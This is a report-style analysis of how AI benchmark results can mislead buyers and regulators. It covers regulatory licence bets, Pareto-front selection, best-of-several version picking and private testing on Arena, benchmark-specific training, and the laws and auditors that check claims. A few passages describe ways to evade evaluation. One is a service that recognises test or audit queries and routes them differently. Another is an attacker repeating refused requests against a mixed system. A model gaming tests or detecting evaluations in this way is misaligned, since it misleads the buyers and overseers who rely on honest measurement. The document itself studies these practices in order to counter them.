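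One kind of licence works like a series of bets. Suppose the regulator requires an accuracy above 80%. The developer stakes its fee, and each right answer raises the stake by 10% while each wrong answer cuts it by 40%.

| True accuracy | Average change per question | Typical stake after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5% | Almost nothing |
| 80% | 0% | 0.07 times the fee |
| 90% | +5% | 32 times the fee, unless the cap is lower |

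The developer can choose larger or smaller bets, but none is profitable on average if the system's accuracy is 80% or less. The regulator never has to decide whether the system passed, but it needs control over what the developer earns, which few regulators have. As an alternative, Singh and colleagues mention a contract with penalties that depend on the evidence.

### Which requirements can a menu enforce?

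A system's evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result. Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can meet both conditions exactly when the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, and closed means that if a sequence of non-compliant distributions converges, its limit is non-compliant too.

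The set of systems that a menu keeps out must be convex. If a developer chooses at random between two systems, its expected earnings from any licence are the weighted average of what it would earn with each. If it can't earn more than the fee with either system, it can't with a mixture, so a menu that keeps out both systems also keeps out all their mixtures. The set must also be closed, because if a developer can earn at most the fee with each system in a sequence, the same is true of the system they approach.

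The proof of the converse uses the fact that a flat boundary can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. Here, the boundary corresponds to a set of payoffs, one for each test result, under which one compliant system earns more on average than any non-compliant one. The regulator can scale and shift these payoffs so that the best-paid non-compliant system earns exactly the fee and no payoff is negative or above the cap. Repeating this for each compliant distribution produces the full menu.

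A developer can't pass by mixing failing systems if the rule sets a minimum for a single average, such as accuracy, or for a total with weights announced in advance. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists usually do allow this. For example, if a regulator requires at least 2 on both coding and safety, systems scoring (3,1) and (1,3) fail, but an even mixture of them scores (2,2) and passes.

### Why Pareto selection fails the test

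Singh and colleagues assume that one developer's outcome doesn't depend on other developers, so they don't cover Pareto selection. Here we apply their theorem by holding the rivals A and B fixed. Suppose the evidence is one answer, marked right or wrong, to a question that is equally likely to test coding or safety. A score of 3 out of 4 on a criterion means the system answers three quarters of the questions on that criterion correctly.

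The rejected set contains (2.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.9) but not their midpoint, (1.9, 1.9). It is therefore not convex, so no menu of licences can separate it exactly.

The set of dominated systems isn't closed either. Systems at (2.9, 0.9), (2.99, 0.99) and so on are all dominated, but they approach (3, 1), which is an exact copy of A and isn't dominated.

### Rejecting the mixtures too

Singh and colleagues suggest rejecting the convex hull of the non-compliant set, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull includes every mixture of points in that set. This conservative rule excludes non-compliant developers, but it also excludes some compliant ones.

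If A and B are the rivals, the hull contains every score vector with no score above 3 and a total of at most 4. The selector could offer three bets: that the coding score is above 3, that the safety score is above 3, and that the total is above 4.

| System | On the Pareto front beside A and B? | Bet that pays on average |
|---|---|---|
| (2.9, 0.9) | No | None |
| (1.9, 1.9) | Yes | None |
| C = (2, 2) | Yes | None, because it only breaks even |
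| (2.2, 2.2) | Yes | Total above 4 |
| (3.2, 0.2) | Yes | Coding above 3 |

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the repair excludes about 18% of the possible score vectors that belong on the front. The excluded vectors all lie in the triangle with corners at (1,1), (3,1) and (1,3), so they represent balanced systems. A hospital that needs at least 2 on both criteria would no longer have C as an option.

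A buyer who cares only about averages could replace C with an even mixture of A and B, which also scores (2,2). *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) allows such mixtures when it draws its front of accuracy against cost, so an agent has to beat every mixture of the others as well as each agent separately. But the buyer would need access to both A and B, and half of the hospital's queries would go to a system with a safety score of 1.

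*Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) gives some idea of the practical effect of such a rule. It compares assignments of models to the roles in an AI workflow by quality and cost, and identifies the points on each front that are best under some fixed weighting. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, only 6 of the 15 points on the front qualify. Yet on all eight benchmarks, the qualifying points preserve more than 99.9% of the front's hypervolume, the area of score combinations that the front matches or beats. The excluded options were therefore mostly close to a mixture of the remaining ones, although a buyer who wanted an excluded option would still have lost it.

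The selector can avoid some of this loss by basing payment on two answers together. This derivation is not in the paper. Suppose a licence pays five times the fee if the system answers both a coding question and a safety question correctly, and nothing otherwise. C succeeds 25% of the time, so it earns 1.25 times the fee on average. The coin-flip mixture succeeds 23% of the time and also makes a profit on average. No dominated system succeeds more than 19% of the time, so they all lose money on average.

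In principle, a larger menu of this kind can separate everything except exact copies of A and B. Two independent answers on each criterion give an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between a system's scores and any chosen vector. A licence can therefore offer a small profit when the scores are near that vector and a loss when they are further away.

This does not contradict the theorem, which allows for every possible distribution of the evidence. For example, a developer could flip one coin before the test to choose a model, then use that model for both questions. This mixture would average (1.9, 1.9) over many tests but get both answers right only 16% of the time. The two-answer licences work only if the answers are independent.

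### Three experiments

Singh and colleagues first simulate a developer that mixes prohibited systems to pass a test. The test has three possible results, and the regulator prohibits the distributions (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). The developer mixes them equally, so each result has a probability of one third. A regulator that compares the evidence only with the three prohibited distributions grants a profitable licence, because the mixture matches none of them, but a regulator that tests against their whole convex hull, which includes every mixture of the three, does not. Singh and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the theorem, so the simulation does not show how often real developers could do this.

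The second experiment concerns spurious features, which are clues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, the background matches the bird, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. The test set has equal numbers of matching and mismatched backgrounds for each type of bird.

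The researchers trained one image classifier in the ordinary way and another with a method that reduces errors on the group of pictures with the highest error rate. They defined the non-compliant set as all mixtures of an ordinarily trained model and a random guesser. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. After 300 samples used to set the baseline, the second classifier's licence grew to the cap, while the fee for the first was never recovered. The difference came mainly from pictures with mismatched backgrounds.

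This result is encouraging for a convex rule, but the regulator built the non-compliant set around the kind of model it wanted to exclude. A real regulator may not have an example of the fault.

The third experiment simulates a fairness rule for a system that makes yes-or-no predictions about people in two groups. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions must be below 0.6. The rate is 10% in one group and higher in the other. The regulator repeatedly draws one person from each group, and the developer bets that the two predictions will differ less than 60% of the time.

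Non-compliant developers lose on average, as intended. Developers with a gap of 0.45 entered, but a compliant developer with a gap of 0.5 stayed out. The bet overstates the gap because predictions for two people can differ by chance even if the system treats both groups alike. This overstatement would matter much more under a stricter limit, such as 0.1. The bet would then exclude a perfectly fair system that approved half of each group, because its predictions for two random people would differ half the time.

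A developer can also meet a limit on unfairness in either direction by mixing models that each break it. If one model favours the first group by 0.7 and another favours the second by 0.7, both break the limit, but an even mixture has no gap between the groups. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) presents this as a benefit, since a random ensemble of unfair classifiers can produce fair outcomes.

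### Is a mixture that scores well a cheat?

Some mixtures are better products. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a router that sends each prompt to the model expected to answer it best. A version of it ranked first on Arena's overall leaderboard. Arena's *Multimodal Max* describes a later version that sent 62% of image-related prompts to one model. Routing the other 38% to other models raised its rating by 12 points.

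A router that recognises the type of query can do better than a coin flip, which only averages the models' scores. If the service at the start of this section sent every coding question to its first model and every safety question to its second, it would score (2.9, 2.9) and pass even the convex-hull rule. Customers would get the performance the test measured if their queries were routed in the same way, but not if the service recognised test questions and treated them differently.

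Claude Fable 5's benchmark scores can depend heavily on whether a second model's answers are counted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that, for safety, classifiers send queries on certain risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users are told when this happens. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the model scored 93.18% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond when Opus answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score is the right one for customers who have the fallback switched on, while the second is closer to what others get. Customers who connect through the programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

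The share of queries that go to each model also depends on the test. For the later Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output across its index. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models assisted with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench. Counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. A selector therefore needs test questions that resemble the buyer's queries.

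The mixture can also change after the test. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on a software benchmark when Anthropic re-released it, about 10 points lower than at launch. Anthropic had added a classifier that diverted more coding requests to Opus. GPT-5 switched to smaller models once a user reached a usage limit, so a heavy user could get a different mixture from the one a tester saw.

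Selectors can ask for the models' separate scores and the rule that chooses between them. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, already records which model produced each answer when Anthropic's fallback is used. Undisclosed mixing is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) studies resellers that secretly send part of their traffic to a weaker model. The auditor requests random output, which differs in characteristic ways between models, and can estimate the weaker model's share of traffic if they have a sample from that model for comparison. A service that recognised these requests could avoid detection by sending them all to the better model.

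Even a fully disclosed mixture can be less safe than its average suggests. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request and another refuses none. An even mixture refuses half, but an attacker who repeats the same request five times will get an answer 97% of the time. A single model that always refuses the same half of harmful requests would have the same average score, but repeating a refused request would not help the attacker.

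## What if the scores are true but the system was tailored to them?

A developer can get an accurate but misleading score without mixing systems. It can build several versions of one system and publish the score of whichever tested best, or it can train the system for the benchmark. In either case, a re-test on the same questions may well confirm the published score.

### The best of several versions

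Every benchmark score combines ability with luck, such as which questions happen to be on the test. A developer who tests N versions and publishes the highest score therefore selects for luck as well as ability. Suppose the versions' true scores vary with a standard deviation of a, the luck in each test has a standard deviation of b, and both follow independent bell curves. On average, the highest of the N scores exceeds the average version's true score by

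m(N) · √(a² + b²),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, or 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. Only a²/(a² + b²) of this gain is a real improvement. The table takes a as 1 point and b as 2 points.

| Versions tested | Published score above the average version | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
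| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The luck disappears if someone tests the chosen version on new questions. It is also smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, because they share some of it.

A leaderboard selects for luck even if every developer tests only one version, because the top score is the highest of many. Xu and colleagues estimated that this effect inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks, and by more than 1 point on half of them. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than that.

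### More criteria, more lucky results

Under Pareto selection, a dominated system needs a lucky score on only one criterion to reach the front. Suppose a single rival keeps the system off the front and leads it on every criterion by one standard deviation of luck. Each version of the system has a 16% chance of testing above the rival on any given criterion. If luck is independent across versions and criteria, testing five versions on two criteria gives the same chance of getting at least one onto the front as testing ten versions on one criterion.

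| Versions tested | One criterion | Two criteria | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 29% | 58% |
| 5 | 58% | 82% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The system at (2.9, 0.9) trails A = (3,1) by 0.1 on both criteria. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is roughly right for tests of 300 questions. With five versions, the system's developer then has an 82% chance of getting at least one onto the front without reporting a false number.

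A developer can do even better by taking each score from a different version. The best of five coding scores and the best of five safety scores would average about (3.02, 1.02), which dominates A. A buyer might be unable to get a system with both scores, because no single version has to achieve them both.

### Private testing on Arena

The best-known evidence of this practice comes from Arena, a site that rates models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let providers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and publish a score only for the model they released. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard.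 It found none from academic laboratories.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They used Cohere's models to measure the benefit of multiple entries. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which Arena rated at 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

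Arena objected that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, since each margin was about 20 points, which makes a 17-point gap unremarkable. But the main concern remains, because a developer who can keep the better of two ratings benefits from this kind of chance difference.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh, Nan and colleagues also ran simulations, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would be rated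 about 14 points too high. Even 11 points is more than half of the 19-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the top rating in November 2026.

Arena also argued that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. Willison replied that Arena had skipped the central point, that developers could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

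### What Arena changed

Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release. Its policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), applies the label to any model tested before release, until the model has "enough" fresh votes. Developers may still test several versions, and the only stated limit is the system's capacity. If a score appears before the model's public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

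New votes reduce the effect of luck on a rating, but how quickly depends on how Arena counts the old ones. If it counts all votes equally, a model with 2,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after keeps half of the excess it gained by luck. Discarding the earlier votes would remove all of that excess at once.

Singh, Nan and colleagues wanted Arena to go further by publishing every score, including those of withdrawn models, and by limiting each provider to perhaps three versions at a time. The published scores would show how many attempts lay behind a result and whether a developer's typical version was much weaker than its best. Fresh votes on the best version cannot show that difference.

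### Llama 4

Fresh votes don't help if customers get a different model from the one voters rated. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the high-ranking entry on Arena was an experimental version of its Maverick model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site said Meta had customised that version to appeal to voters and should have made this clearer. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version of Maverick to the leaderboard and changed its policy.

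Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He described using different models for different benchmarks. Each score reported this way can be accurate even though no single system that anyone can buy achieves all of them.

### Submitting near-copies openly

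A developer can also benefit from luck without any private testing, by releasing several nearly identical models and letting the leaderboard rank them all. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study this tactic. In their model, each developer has some distinct models and decides how many copies of each to submit. Users then vote on pairs, and a model of quality R beats one of quality R′ with probability

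eᴿ / (eᴿ + eᴿ′).

The site ranks models by quality, which it estimates from a limited number of votes per pair. Developers gain by having the top model on leaderboards they care about, such as the one for all models or the one for models below a certain price.

An extra copy of a model gets its own votes, which gives its developer another chance of coming first. It also changes the other models' ratings slightly because they now compete against it, and this may help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that the first effect outweighs the second when there are enough models and votes, provided that the copied model has a reasonable chance of coming first on a leaderboard that matters to its developer, and that the developer isn't already sure to win there. For example, if ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits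 ten copies instead of one, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%.

They also simulated voting with ratings taken from Arena on January 1, 2026. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were largest in specialised rankings such as coding, where pairs of models averaged fewer than 30 votes and many ratings were close together. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

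### Making developers rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each developer to rank its own models before the votes come in. If a model then gets a higher rating than one its developer ranked above it, the site lowers its rating to match. Cohere's two identical copies had ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. If Cohere had ranked the luckier copy first, the ratings would stand. If it had ranked the other copy first, both would get 1,052. Since Cohere could not know in advance which copy would be luckier, its best rating would be no higher on average than if it had submitted only one.

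Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough votes and models, a developer can gain at most a negligible amount by submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model. This holds whatever rankings the developers submit. If the rankings are correct, the rule also never increases the largest error in the ratings. In the simulations, submitting copies brought almost no benefit on average, although some models gained up to about two places.

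However, developers may have a reason to submit a false ranking. Suppose a developer's closed model is slightly better than its downloadable one, but only the downloadable model can win a leaderboard. Ranking the closed model first could lower the downloadable model's rating if the closed model is rated poorly by chance. Applying the rule within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models can then appear in different orders on different leaderboards. The rule is also weak against copies submitted one at a time, because a developer can keep adding a new copy at the top of its list until one gets a high rating by chance.

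### Do near-copies help under Pareto selection?

If the selector knew every true score, an exact copy would add only a second entry, because it would be on the front only if the original was. With noisy scores, each copy gets another chance to score well by luck on every criterion, as in the earlier table of versions and criteria. The theorem about copies applies directly to charts of rating against cost. Ties aside, a system is on the front of such a chart exactly when it has the highest rating among all systems that cost no more than it does. Such a system has won one of the price-limited leaderboards in the model of Hays and colleagues.

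Their remedy can be extended to benchmarks with several noisy criteria, although their paper doesn't do this. Before testing, each developer ranks its systems separately on each criterion. The selector then lowers scores so that no copy has a higher coding score than the copy its developer ranked first for coding, and likewise for safety. So if any copy reaches the front, a system with the coding score of the copy ranked first for coding and the safety score of the copy ranked first for safety would reach it too. If luck on each criterion is independent, a single submission is just as likely to get that pair of scores, so submitting extra copies doesn't improve the developer's chance of reaching the front.

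A developer could still submit versions that really differ. If the competing systems are A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3), one developer could adjust a single system to produce versions at (2.2, 1.8), (2, 2) and (1.8, 2.2), which would take three of the five places on the front. Some buyers may value the choice, but a selector who wants a shortlist of different developers would need to limit the number of entries from each.

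### Training for the benchmark

When a developer picks the version of a system that scores highest on a benchmark, the score falls when someone tests that version again on new questions. Retesting on new questions would also expose training on the test questions themselves. But if the developer trained the system on many similar tasks in the benchmark's format, its score can stay high on new questions too. That training may teach some useful skill, but less than the higher score suggests.

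*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored about four times the previous best on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, but was statistically tied with two other models on unpublished puzzles of the same kind. In one puzzle environment, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, which suggests that it was already familiar with them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues tested the effect of such training. They kept the training budget fixed and raised Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts designed to resemble Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not hold for human votes. Developers can collect such data through private testing, because they see the prompts that users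 send to their models. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts when it had one version on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

Under Pareto selection, such training on one benchmark can be enough to keep a system from being dominated. To lead a ranking by mean score, Gordienko and colleagues found, a typical model would need such training on many datasets.

### When does competition in benchmark training settle down?

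*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this competition as a game. Each developer has a system of fixed underlying ability and decides how much benchmark-specific training to add, and the system's score depends on both. The developer receives a reward that depends on its rank, minus the cost of the training. The developers know one another's abilities, but the benchmark's designer does not.

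The results assume that, with equal training, the abler system scores higher. They also assume that each further unit of training raises the score by less than the one before and costs at least as much. Finally, they assume that the extra training a weaker system needs to match an abler one never shrinks as the target score rises.

In an equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing only their own choice. Chen and colleagues prove that if the game has an equilibrium without random choices, that equilibrium ranks the systems by ability. If it ranked a weaker system above a stronger one, the stronger system's developer could reach the same score with less extra training. So if the higher rank were worth the training to the weaker system's developer, it would also be worth it to the stronger system's developer.

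They also prove that no developer does any benchmark-specific training in such an equilibrium. The developer in last place gains nothing from training that leaves it last, so it does none. The developer just above it then doesn't need to train to defend its place, and the same reasoning applies to each developer further up the ranking. This outcome is stable only if, for every neighbouring pair in the ranking, overtaking the higher system would cost at least as much as the better place is worth.

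If overtaking is cheaper than that, no such equilibrium exists. Suppose first place is worth $5 million more than second, and the developer in second place can overtake for $1 million. It overtakes, the leader responds, and both keep training until the next step would cost the weaker developer more than $5 million. The weaker developer then gives up, the leader no longer needs its extra training, and overtaking costs $1 million again. A published ranking therefore records only one point in this cycle and may be in the wrong order.

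Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally create races of this kind. Under their theorem, whether a benchmark does so depends on the rewards for each rank, which they did not measure for any real leaderboard. Their conclusion is most plausible where scores are close together, because overtaking a competitor then takes little effort.

### Pareto selection can settle on the wrong systems

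The guarantee that any stable outcome is correct does not extend to Pareto selection, as an example not in the paper shows. Systems A and B are on the front at (3,1) and (1,3), and A dominates a third system with an underlying ability of (2.9, 0.9). With a little training for the safety benchmark, the third system scores (2.9, 1.01) and joins the front. This outcome is stable if developers care only about admission. A's developer has no reason to respond, because A is still on the front, and the third system's developer has no reason to stop, because without the training its system would be dominated again.

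The outcome is stable as long as the training costs less than admission is worth, even though A is better on both abilities. Competition alone will not correct a Pareto front distorted by benchmark-specific training, because a newcomer can join the front without removing another system, so other developers have no reason to respond. In a ranking, a system that overtakes a rival takes its place, and the response from the rival's developer keeps the wrong order from lasting.

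### Giving every system the same preparation

Chen and colleagues recommend tune-before-test, in which the tester trains every submitted model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. Since training has diminishing returns, models that their developers have already prepared gain little from this step, while unprepared models catch up. Overtaking another model also takes more effort, because all the models have used up the easy gains. With enough shared preparation, no developer finds further training worthwhile, and the models rank by ability.

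To estimate how much is enough, the researchers trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for ability. Without shared preparation, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of shared preparation, changing it would take at least 384,668 extra steps. The researchers got that figure by extending fitted curves far beyond the experiment's 3,000 steps, so it is only a rough estimate of a large increase.

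They calculate that about four steps of shared preparation would deter the easiest overtaking if a better place is worth as much as 1,000 training steps. But 1,000 steps on a small model cost very little, and a place near the top of a major leaderboard could be worth far more. The tester would then need much more preparation, and would have to estimate the value of each place to know how much.

The method has other drawbacks. The tester pays to train every model, and under Pareto selection would have to do so for each criterion. The tester also has to be able to train the models, which is straightforward for downloadable ones but requires the developer's cooperation for the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting score mixes a model's existing ability with how well it adapts during the evaluation. This matters especially for safety, because a model that learns to refuse harmful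 requests during the tester's training may still answer them in the version that customers use.

### Does a shared test make systems alike?

Developers who train for the same criteria might end up with similar systems, which would leave a Pareto front with little choice. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among several abilities to win as many comparisons as possible. If all developers turn investment into ability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical systems. Large enough differences in their strengths can instead lead them to specialise. In one example with two developers, each gets four times as much from investing in its own strong area as the other would, and each invests only there. But developers with very different strengths can also build similar systems,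 because the shared test rewards them all for the same abilities.

The researchers compared this theory with Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. For every 10 points further a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next release improved there by about 4.8 points more. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its advantage over the fiftieth by 66%. But in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, was consistently better at creative writing than expected from its overall rating.

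Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused these trends, and developers would probably work on their weaknesses without one. But smaller gaps make all the tactics above more effective. If rivals are only a few points apart, a lucky version or a little benchmark-specific training is enough to change which systems are on the Pareto front.

### Which remedies restore the link between score and ability?

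Each remedy addresses a different cause of misleading scores.

| Remedy | Removes luck from choosing a version? | Stops gains from memorised answers? | Offsets training for the type of task? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | No | Yes, while they stay secret | No | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
| Fresh questions after the developer has chosen a version | Yes, if earlier results don't count | Yes | No | New questions for every round |
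| Developers rank their own models in advance | Largely, for copies submitted together | No | No | Developers may misreport the order |
| Same preparation for every model | No | No | Yes, if there is enough of it | Training and access for every model |

Keeping the questions hidden is the most familiar remedy, but Xu and colleagues point out that luck inflates the top scores on private tests too. Longer tests reduce the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many questions. On SWE-bench Verified, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.45 points would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500.

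Secrecy can also change what developers work on in unintended ways. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. When both the questions and the weight given to each ability were kept secret, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks but widened on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden parts rewarded. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and they chose many of its numbers themselves.

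A selector can combine the remedies by first freezing each model's version, then giving every model the same preparation on practice tasks, and finally testing it on new questions. This removes most of the advantage from lucky versions, memorised answers and specialised training, but it requires the selector to run something more like an exam than a leaderboard.

Even new tasks will not help if the benchmark rewards the wrong thing. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* cites a study in which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined code that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected a growing share of that code, for reasons such as poor quality or missing the point of the problem. New tasks with the same kind of automatic test would reward code with the same faults.

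## What checks and penalties exist, and are they strong enough?

Checks and penalties deter a developer from reporting a false score only if someone is likely to catch it and the penalty outweighs the gain. In late 2026, AI developers rarely face both conditions. Outsiders often re-test the coding and science scores of well-known models, but none of the main AI laws sets a fine for publicly inflating those scores. The laws do punish false statements about severe risks, but outsiders can seldom check those statements.

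### Laws against false statements

| Law | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Does it cover an ordinary benchmark score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the European Commission's requests for information about a general-purpose model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only in a reply to the Commission |
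| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its own safety framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Materially false or misleading statements about severe risks and safety plans | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
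| US securities law, Rule 10b-5 | Untrue statements of material fact in connection with trading in securities | Securities and Exchange Commission, Justice Department, investors | $25 million criminal fine for a company, with no fixed limit on investors' damages | Yes, if it would matter to a reasonable investor |
| US consumer law, Section 5 of the FTC Act | Deceptive commercial claims | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order to stop, then over $50,000 for each breach of the order | Yes |

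The European fine, which the Commission has been able to impose since August 2, 2026, depends on who receives the misleading information. Article 53 of the Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document their test results and give them to the Commission on request. A developer whose system scored 79% risks the fine if it reports 81% to the Commission, but Article 101's rule on misleading information does not apply if it gives the Commission the true figure and puts 81% in a press release. A smaller fine, of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, covers misleading replies to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

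SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Understating a model's score on a test of bioweapons knowledge could therefore break the law, but overstating its refusal rate for everyday harmful requests probably would not. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and its fines apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

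Securities law can apply to an ordinary benchmark score because an exact number is a statement of fact. Investors who sue a listed developer such as Alphabet or Meta must show that the company knew the score was false or was reckless about it, and that the false score caused them to lose money. But two extra points on one benchmark can put a system on the Pareto front without moving the share price, so investors may have no loss to show.

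The FTC has acted on a false accuracy figure at least once. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general text in tests. The settlement barred Workado from making claims without evidence but included no fine.

### Who checks the claims?

Most checks on capability scores come from independent organisations such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. They publish their results without asking the developer, but they cannot impose penalties, and they normally test models only after customers can use them.

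Governments can sometimes test models before release. CAISI, the US testing institute, has agreements with developers to do this, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). In August 2026 the White House reviewed a testing framework with four companies. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) explains that developers may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release but don't have to. Nolan (2026) reported that month that the White House was keeping the framework private. Buyers can't base a selection on tests if they don't know what the tests contain.

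Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's job as monitoring model safety and does not call for repeating coding benchmarks.

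Outside assessors already work inside two of the companies. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms below come from METR's own reports, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's statements, some of which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

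| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope, for four months | Selected models and records, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
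| Can the assessor disclose that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its work, and other researchers think the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

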